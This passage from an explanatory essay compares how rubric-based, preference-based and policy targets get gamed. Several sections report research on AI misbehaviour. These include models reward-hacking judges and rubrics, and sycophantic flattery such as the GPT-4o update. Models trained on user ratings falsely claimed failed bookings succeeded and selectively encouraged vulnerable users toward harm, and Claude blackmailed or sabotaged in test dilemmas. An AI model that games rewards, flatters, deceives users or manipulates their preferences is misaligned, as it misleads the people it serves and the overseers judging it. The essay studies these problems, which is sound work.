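This is diverted effort, because the trained model really did include more of what the rubric listed, but the rest of the answer got worse. A stronger judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

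One reason may lie in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify about 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of presentation. Only 8.6 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The model being trained went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the inclusion criteria to 42.5 per cent, while its success on the other criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. Disclaimers are among the easiest points to earn, because a sentence advising the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

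Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead someone, so adding a few prohibitions may achieve little. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's score on HealthBench stayed at 37.2. They suspect that the language model that wrote the pitfalls had not anticipated the mistakes the trained model would make.

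The evidence for the two causes differs in strength. The researchers tested judge error directly by changing only the judge, and got a different result. The reversal in the panel's preferences is also good evidence that the rubric left out something the panel cared about. But the link between the 90 per cent figure and the worse answers is correlational. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those that met more criteria for inclusion were longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Nobody retrained the model on a more balanced rubric to see whether this would stop the pattern. The closest test is the medical experiment that compared summed with grouped criteria, where adding a criterion about relevance and scope recovered part of the lost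 appropriateness.

The share of claims that were false did not rise with the number of criteria met, so the model may have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. The panel's instructions tied the factual correctness rating to the number of false claims, which puts a long answer at a disadvantage even if its error rate is the same. Counting false claims may be fair to patients, who could act on any one of them, but it means the fall from 4.85 to 4.00 does not show that the model's individual claims had become less reliable.

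The panel in the "rubric-free" comparison also worked from a kind of list. Its instructions were to rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The disagreement was therefore between ratings based on a broad list of qualities and ratings based on a detailed list of contents. No doctors or patients compared the answers.

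The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench's questions. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that effects were weaker there because HealthBench's criteria are better balanced, with 22.5 per cent of the weight on things to avoid. That can't explain the ratings, because the model never trained on those criteria and the panel rated the answers without seeing them. The difference in questions is a likelier explanation. The size of the loss in the main experiment may not hold for medical advice in general.

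### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers can't see a judge's biases directly or know exactly when a model begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting a bias themselves. They rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, with

$$\text{reward} = \text{ordinary rubric score} + 0.5\,b,$$

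where $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was a set of particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself or an unusual format. Because the researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, they could see whether the model was getting better at the task or only collecting the bonus.

The researchers tested each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, where its total reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model may have produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

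| Feature | Task | Odds ratio in early training | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers before any gaming began. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Within each task, the more strongly a feature was associated with good answers, the sooner the model exploited it. Wang and colleagues think this is because training first reinforces the feature by accident, along with the good answers that happen to contain it. Six cases can't establish a general rule, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. If the pattern holds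 more generally, the biases that a model finds first will tend to be hard to spot, because early in training they look like signs of quality.

The gaming spread faster when the feature was easier to produce. The unusual format spread more slowly than the other features. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66 per cent of the time and the others at least 95 per cent of the time.

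Exploiting a bonus damaged real performance to varying degrees. On a separate test of following instructions, the untrained model scored 31.7 and a model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, while models that exploited a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On health questions, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Most of that gain disappeared when training included a bonus for particular words (44.4) or for blessings (43.2). With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, below that of the untrained model.

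This experiment gives much firmer evidence about cause and effect than correlations within an ordinary training run, although half a point is a large bonus when a score above 0.5 counts as success. It also weakens the contrast between lists and preferences, because a list-based target is only as objective as the judge that applies it. The written criteria never mentioned blessings or self-praise, but if a judge favors them, that bias becomes part of the target, and the model can game it as it could game a reward model.

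### Principles used as reasons

A developer can also use a written list without scoring anything against it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends its model Claude to have. An earlier version emphasised explicit principles and guardrails more, and judgement in particular situations less, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Such principles can serve as scoring criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards to an early method of that kind. But a model can also learn from the text itself and from examples that explain the reasons behind it.

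Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training of this sort with training on cases similar to a test. The test put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, and the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also discussed the ethics of what it was doing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

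In the best training examples, a user asked for advice about their own ethical dilemma and Claude gave a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. These examples didn't resemble the test, yet three million tokens of them (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases that included reasons. Their effect also carried over better to a broad automated audit of the model's behaviour. The researchers found that training on test-like cases could improve the test result without improving the audit result.

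In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Neither was written to match the test, yet the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

It isn't certain that the reasons made the difference, because the examples with reasons were also better written. Careful editing had a large effect. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. Anthropic was also testing its own models, mostly on tests it had designed.

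The comparison with rubrics is even looser, because the model in these experiments mostly imitated examples or learned from documents and so had no score to raise by trial and error. The results suggest that explained principles generalise better than a collection of correct cases, but they don't show whether a model that had learned the principles would keep to them once a faulty rubric rewarded it for violating them. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in training that encourages it, and they think developers will also have to find ways to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

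## How preference-based targets are gamed

A written list rewards only what somebody thought to include. People comparing two answers can reject one for being condescending, muddled or beside the point, even if no rubric mentions those faults. A parent who received the 10,890-character reply about a baby's fever could object to its length without a criterion for it. But a model trained on people's choices can exploit errors in the record of those choices, and it can also influence the people choosing, by flattering them or changing what they want.

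### From choices to a reward

In preference training, people choose which of two answers they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The fitting step needs an assumption about how choices relate to what people value. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the standard one, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B are worth $r_A$ and $r_B$ to the rater, the probability of choosing A is

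$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ measures how erratic the choices are. With $\tau = 1$, a rater picks an answer that is one point better 73 per cent of the time, and one that is two points better 88 per cent of the time. Fitting works backwards from the choices to the scores that make them most likely.

Training then looks for the behaviour $\pi$ that solves

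$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat{r}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_0) \le K.$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_0$ is the model's behaviour before training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed, and $K$ limits that change.

Preference data records which of two answers a rater chose, but not why. If raters pick a longer answer because it is more accurate, the reward model may learn to favour accuracy, length or both. This ambiguity is the drawback of a method that can catch faults nobody wrote down.

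### Exploiting errors in the reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model optimises a score learned from human preferences too hard. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored those answers with the large one.

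One of their methods was to generate $n$ answers to a question and keep the one that the small reward model scored highest. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence from the original behaviour, they found that the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ the growing damage. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. The researchers chose this formula after trying up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell.

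Ordinary noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Each extra point on the model's score then brings half a point of real improvement on average, so higher-scoring answers should still tend to be better. Since the true score did fall, the errors must have followed a different pattern. For instance, a reward model might be accurate about typical answers but badly wrong about the strange ones that score highest.

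More data helps, but slowly. In a simplified mathematical model, Aouad and colleagues prove that $M$ comparisons can't support an average gain larger than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true values among possible answers and $p$ is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given question. If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37 per cent. The limit on how far the model may move should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. A developer who lets it move further risks making the answers worse.

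Experiments tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and much smaller reward models that learned from it. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$, even when added noise reversed a third of the choices. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they can still be gamed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that one of Gao and colleagues' formulas also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of people's.

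A reward model's errors resemble those of a rubric's judge, because both give the model being trained credit that a careful person would refuse. False credit on a rubric is easier to trace because it belongs to one named criterion, while a reward model gives only a single number. Researchers can still ask people whether they like the answers the reward model scores highly, but that check works only if people's choices are a good guide to quality.

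### Pleasing the rater

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reward flattery if people chose flattering answers.

The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

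The update looked fine on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but no test required for release measured it, so this objective was listed without an indicator.

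OpenAI's explanation is preliminary, and the release combined several changes, so the explanation can't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Other companies' models were sycophantic too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models on average took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

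The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic version gave 25 per cent higher ratings of how right they were in the conflict, and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the sycophantic version, even though it made people less willing to repair the relationship.

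### Do raters really prefer flattery?

The obvious explanation is that raters like answers that agree with them and models learn to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this in three datasets of human preferences. A language model, which matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time, graded how agreeable each answer was. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable, in percentage points.

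| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because people like answers that agree with them when they are right. The worrying figure is the 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, where voters often favoured answers that endorsed a mistaken view on a moral or personal question. Raters in the Community Alignment project slightly preferred answers that agreed less with such views. The preference seems to depend a good deal on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

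A weak preference in the data can become a strong tendency after training. Counting ties as half, the crowdworkers chose the more agreeable answer about 55 per cent of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula with $\tau = 1$, that corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. In the standard theory of this training, such a gap multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ lets training change the model's behaviour more. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise more than sevenfold, so a model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 88 per cent of the time. This assumes that the reward model rewards agreement in general, not just agreement with people who are right.

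*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains the mechanism in more detail. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of change depends on the covariance between reward and endorsing the user's view, measured across the answers the model gives before RLHF. If the answers that endorse the user's view tend to earn more reward, training will produce more of them.

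Sycophancy can also come from sources other than preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model on rubrics that stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained on rubrics that played those values down. They had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models.

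### How much does flattery distort decisions?

A flattering adviser may still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting share prices or dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

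The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's side than against it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learned something from the advice and allowed for its slant. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than those who had no chatbot.

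This is consistent with the experiments on personal conflicts, which compared a sycophantic AI with a franker one and had no group without AI. A sycophantic AI's advice can be worse than a franker AI's and still be better than no advice. The tasks were also very different, since most people have less pride at stake in a share-price forecast than in a quarrel with a friend.

The two studies seem to disagree about what users like. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. A likely explanation is that people enjoy some flattery but tire of more, and that ordinary models are already near the level they like best. If so, people's choices would limit how sycophantic an optimiser makes a model, but the limit would be the amount of flattery people enjoy, which may be more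 than is good for them.

### Changing what people want

A system can also earn approval by making people easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this argument. The usual model of an AI system's task scores each action with one fixed function, but in this paper's model the score depends on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world.

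Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one costs the system 100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one earns 100 points. Suppose the system maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them,

$$U = R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(a_H),$$

where $a_t$ is what the system does at step $t$, $R_{\theta_t}$ is the rating Bob gives it in his state of mind at that step, and $H$ is the number of steps. The initial loss and the first gain cancel out. If there are three steps or more, the system does best by converting him.

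Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible states of mind, where the system can permanently move the person from one to the other. If the best average reward per step after the change is clearly higher than the best available without it, then any system that behaves optimally over a long enough period will cause the change. The system loses some reward once by causing the change but gains reward at every later step, so over enough steps the total gain exceeds the loss.

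Limiting a system to short-term planning doesn't solve the problem, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but makes people distrust the site later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait, but it would also have more time to benefit from converting Bob. Similarly, OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people come to resent, but it wouldn't protect them from influence they come to welcome.

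The other possible solution is to choose more carefully which of a person's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options and find a fault in each.

| Preferences the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Any influence is fine if the person finally approves |
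| Those the person had at the start | The system may hold the person to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping the person to better ones |
| Current ones, with no influence on them allowed | The system may be able to do very little |
| Current ones, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
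| All of them, so that none would rate the result worse than inaction | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Serving a person's original wishes can even turn the person against them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system designed to serve that ambition would keep encouraging him to write despite his misery.

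### Why a list has no exact counterpart

When a school drills its pupils for a reading test, what counts as reading stays the same, so an outsider can still check whether they can read by giving them an ordinary book. Under a preference-based target, the standard is the person's own preferences, which the system can change. If a researcher later asked Bob whether he liked his recommendations, he would truthfully say yes. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the reward model on fresh data may not help, because the person may restate the preference that the system gave them. This is the adaptive-preference problem again, except that here the system is rewarded for causing the adaptation.

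An older survey could show that Bob had changed, but not whether the change was for the worse. The same numbers would describe a tutor who gets a reluctant child to love books, despite some complaints in the first week. Carroll and colleagues note that retelling Bob's story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. Telling good influence from bad requires some view of what is good for people, or of which kinds of influence are fair, and the preferences don't provide that view.

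In a list-based objective, the closest equivalent to changing people's preferences is an indicator that redefines its goal, as when equality for women came to mean equal numbers of boys and girls in school. The Beijing platform still recorded the earlier, broader meaning, so critics could compare the two without having to ask people whose minds had changed.

### Models trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from users played by other language models. It soon learned harmful ways to please them:

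- In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- When a booking failed, it said that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about something harmful, such as starting to smoke, it left out the drawbacks so that more of them went ahead.
- On political questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

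A model that lies about having booked a ticket is much like a clinic that files a false vaccination report. The user rates what the model says about the ticket and can't see that there is no ticket.

In the most troubling version, only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting would reward harmful advice, and the model received some background on each user. It learned to identify those few and encouraged them, but behaved properly with everyone else. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after this kind of training. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

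These experiments are stronger evidence of flattery and deception than of lasting changes in what people want. The users in the therapy setting already wanted to do the harmful thing. The smoking case is closest to Bob's, since the model changed what users did and this improved their later ratings. But the researchers had programmed users to enjoy the harmful choice, and they call the set-up unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model learns to change users' behavior when doing so raises its ratings, but it doesn't measure how often this would work with real people.

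In a later, more conceptual paper, *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence is unavoidable, because people form their preferences partly through the tools they use and even through the questions researchers ask them. Patients, for example, judge the same treatment differently depending on whether they hear its survival rate or its death rate. Kanwal and Tran want developers to manage how AI changes people's preferences over time. Among other conditions, the person must endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes must not come from manipulation. The proposal is sensible, but its conditions are themselves a list, and a developer who turned them into a score would have to guard against gaming of that score too.

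### Happiness and satisfaction as official targets

Economists worried about the same weakness in public policy well before developers trained chatbots on ratings. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who study happiness, argue that governments should not try to maximise a national happiness score. If the score mattered politically, governments would have a reason to manipulate it, and citizens would have a reason to misreport their happiness to influence policy. They would rather use happiness research to improve the institutions through which people pursue their own aims. Their warning is a prediction based on incentives, and few governments have made enough depend on a happiness score to test it.

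Patient satisfaction has been tested more extensively as a target. Since 2012, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has based part of its hospital payments on a patient survey. Doctors complained that questions about pain relief put pressure on them to prescribe opioids. Medicare later dropped those questions from the payment formula, although there was little evidence that they had increased prescribing.

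Research on whether satisfied patients get better care is mixed. William Boulding and colleagues found in 2011 that hospitals with more satisfied patients had fewer patients return within 30 days. Joshua Fenton and colleagues found in 2012 that the most satisfied patients in a large American sample spent more on health care and were more likely to die in the following years. Neither study was an experiment, and very ill people may get more attention and so report more satisfaction. Both studies used data from before the payments began, so they help assess whether satisfaction is a good measure of care but provide little evidence on whether paying for it made it a worse one.

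### Should preferences be the target at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preference-based targets have a more basic problem than gaming. It criticises the ideas that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents in general should do something similar, and that an AI system should therefore satisfy the preferences of its user or the combined preferences of everyone. On its account, people work out their preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, and sometimes have no settled preference between two very different options. A single score shows neither how people reached a preference nor whether they had a settled one.

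Combining many people's choices can also hide harm to a minority. If most raters fail to notice an insult aimed at that group, it will look harmless in the totals, even if the people it targets would have objected strongly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected should negotiate. A good assistant, for instance, would respect its user's values, admit when it doesn't know what the user wants and refuse to harm others. They argue that much existing training already works this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they would enjoy it, so their choices are evidence about a standard. If that is right, flattery arises partly because developers ask raters the wrong question. But relying on standards also makes the proposal more like an objective-list target, and developers would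 still need a rubric or a reward model to train a system on it.

One defence of preferences is to count only those that people would have if they were well informed and had thought things through. This deals fairly well with flattery, since few people would choose false praise if they knew it was false. It may help Bob too, if he became a conspiracy theorist only because he believed things that aren't true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution but object that people's preferences sometimes change without any mistake. A person who takes up a new way of life may be no better or worse informed than before, so more information wouldn't settle which set of preferences to serve. In practice, nobody can observe what a person would want under ideal conditions, so a developer would have to estimate it, and a system could exploit errors in the estimate.

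A stronger defence of preference-based targets is that they respect people's own judgement. People know things about their lives that no list-writer does, and someone who asks for comfort after a bereavement isn't making a mistake that a rubric should correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that learning from preferences can be appropriate for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. A traveller who says she prefers the slower train has usually told the assistant all it needs to know. She will also soon find out whether it booked the right one, whereas a patient given comforting but wrong advice may not soon find out that it was wrong.

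## Detecting and repairing gaming under each kind of target

Unless someone with nothing to gain checks, a patient may never learn that a chatbot's advice was wrong, or a minister that a clinic invented its figures. Governments and developers can also change a target that people have learned to game, make it harder to predict, or let more people criticise it. Most of these remedies work better for lists than for preferences.

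### Independent measurement

In a household survey, interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask about births, deaths, schooling and health. Many poor countries have little else to compare with the official figures, because many births and deaths go unrecorded, as Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* points out.

Much of this evidence comes from one programme, the Demographic and Health Surveys, which carried out more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries between 1984 and 2025 and published the data free, according to evidence given to the British Parliament by Abdel Ghany (2026), a researcher who uses the surveys. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that more than 30 indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals depend on them. For the least developed countries, the surveys supplied 57 per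 cent of the data on deaths before age five in the UN's 2024 population estimates, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026).

The United States was the DHS Program's main funder. In early 2025 it cancelled a contract worth about $237 million that was due to run until 2029. The cancellation affected some 60 planned surveys, including those already in progress for 25 countries. The Gates Foundation then gave $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million. The DHS Program says the Gates money keeps the website and archive open and helps to pay for selected surveys. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way. But the programme has stopped training local staff and researching survey methods, and the Gates grant ends in June 2028. A UN task force plans to report on longer-term solutions in March 2027.

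Abdel Ghany sees a strong case for cheaper, country-led surveys, because relying on a single donor proved fragile. National statistical agencies already collected the data and own it, so the surveys were never wholly independent of government. They were hard to manipulate mainly because countries used a common questionnaire, outsiders checked the quality, and anyone could download the data and redo the calculations. These shared safeguards may be the hardest part to fund, because no single country has much reason to pay for them. A government that ran its survey without them could more easily delay or soften an unflattering result.

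A similar problem arises when international agencies correct a country's figures. The IAEG-SDGs, which chose the indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals, wants countries to be able to review data about themselves, especially estimates and adjusted figures. That would catch mistakes, and agencies don't always explain their adjustments. But corrections like WHO and UNICEF's to vaccination reports would be much less useful if the government that sent the report could block them. In the early years of the goals, some disagreements between countries and agencies ended with nobody publishing a figure.

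In AI training, the counterpart of a survey is a second judge, or held-out criteria, with no effect on the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, checked models this way every 20 training steps, on medical and scientific questions outside the training data. Their second, stronger judge cost 20 times as much to run as the training judge, which supplied the reward, so they could afford only occasional checks. A model trained on medical rubrics improved under both judges until about step 240. By step 600, the training judge's score had risen to 72 per cent, while the stronger judge's had fallen from 31 to about 28. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but if it were merely stricter, its scores would be lower throughout rather than falling while the training judge's rose.

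A developer could also use a better judge to supply the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible judges with their panel of three stronger models and found that the weaker judges were mostly too generous. On science answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 19.8 per cent of criteria and wrongly refused it on 4.4 per cent. But a good judge does not have to be very large. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on about 90 per cent of criteria, compared with 92 per cent for a version six times its size. It can also matter who carries out the check. In Andhra Pradesh, for example, officials from outside the school brought tests on tablets to classrooms.

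Independent measurement is less useful for a preference-based target. New raters can show that a reward model predicts people's preferences incorrectly, but not whether what people prefer is good for them.

### Changing the target

Once a check has exposed a bad indicator, someone needs the authority to replace it. The stricter water indicator was adopted only with a new set of goals. Under the Sustainable Development Goals, the IAEG-SDGs can make small refinements every year, and it carried out larger reviews in 2020 and 2025. It may change an indicator that doesn't measure its target adequately, lacks data or has become unworkable. The UN Statistical Commission, an annual meeting of the world's chief statisticians, is responsible for the indicators as a whole. Neither body can change the goals or targets, which governments agreed on in 2015.

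The rules for the 2025 review favoured stability. The list could not grow, any new indicator needed an agreed method and enough data, and changes were allowed only in exceptional cases. These rules make it harder for a government to remove an embarrassing indicator, but also harder to add a neglected subject, which is the problem Langford and Winkler saw in the Millennium Goals.

Countries help choose the indicators that measure them. The IAEG-SDGs acknowledges that when it drew up the original list, some members had instructions from their governments to oppose politically sensitive indicators. International agencies also sometimes lobbied ministries for indicators whose methods worried the group. Such pressure is the main danger with an open list, though it eased over the years.

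In its 2026 review of ten years of monitoring, the group calls the framework a major achievement on balance but too complex for many countries. Many of the 26 experts who worked on the review had helped to set up the framework. The group wants the next framework to have fewer targets, with numbers and deadlines where possible, and a small core of indicators that are comparable across countries. Regions and countries could keep more detailed lists of their own.

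The review's case for a shorter list rests largely on cost and missing data. Producing the indicators that already had an agreed method would cost $2.8 to $3 billion a year across 144 low- and middle-income countries, according to one early estimate. Countries expected extra money for this, but most of it never came. Coverage of trend data (at least two figures since 2015) is still below 30 per cent for the goals on gender equality, cities, climate and institutions.

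Kim (2023), in *Augment the SDG indicator framework*, argues for adding indicators rather than cutting them. Indicators influence what governments do as well as record it, and Kim thinks the existing 231, most of them quantitative, are too few for targets with so many aspects. The indicators already risk displacing the targets they are meant to support, and cutting the list would make this worse. Koerber, in *Eyes on the data*, is more critical of the whole approach and considers setting goals through indicators an important reason why the world is so far from reaching the development goals.

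Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete lists supports Kim's worry. But the model assumes that the listed items direct effort, and an indicator can't direct much effort if most countries have no data for it. The review also acknowledges that accepting incomplete coverage could let countries avoid subjects on which they are doing badly.

The two proposals would conflict less if donors rewarded progress only on a short list of indicators and used surveys to check a much longer list every few years. Routine reporting would stay cheap, and the surveys would still show whether something off the short list was getting worse. Kim and the IAEG-SDGs do agree on one reform, which is to consider how to measure a target while governments are still negotiating it.

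A developer can change a preference-based target without a committee, by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model. Retraining corrects errors about what people like, but it can't undo changes the system has made to their preferences.

### Targets that are hard to predict

People can't aim precisely at a measure if they don't know what will count. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes several ways to use this uncertainty to limit gaming, along with their drawbacks.

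| Strategy | How it hinders gaming | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People don't know which measure counts | People work it out over time, or an insider tells them; it seems unfair |
| Randomisation | Chance decides which measures count, or how much | The weights no longer match what matters; rewards seem arbitrary |
| Diversification | More measures leave fewer things off the list | Each measure has its own loopholes and takes time to collect |
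| Judging after the fact | Someone settles the measures or weights once the work is done | Feedback comes late; whoever decides may be biased or corrupt |

Secrecy works best for a measure that people face only once. An exam board can keep its questions secret because it writes new ones every year, although pupils still benefit from knowing the usual types. Diversification works only if the measures have different weaknesses. A school judged on reading and arithmetic has a reason to cut art lessons, and it would have less reason if art lessons counted too. But if pupils are cheating in tests, testing them in more subjects won't help.

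Some of the strategies work better together. An education authority could announce several measures in advance and draw their weights by lot at the end of the year. Schools couldn't safely concentrate on one measure, and nobody could accuse an official of choosing weights to favour a school.

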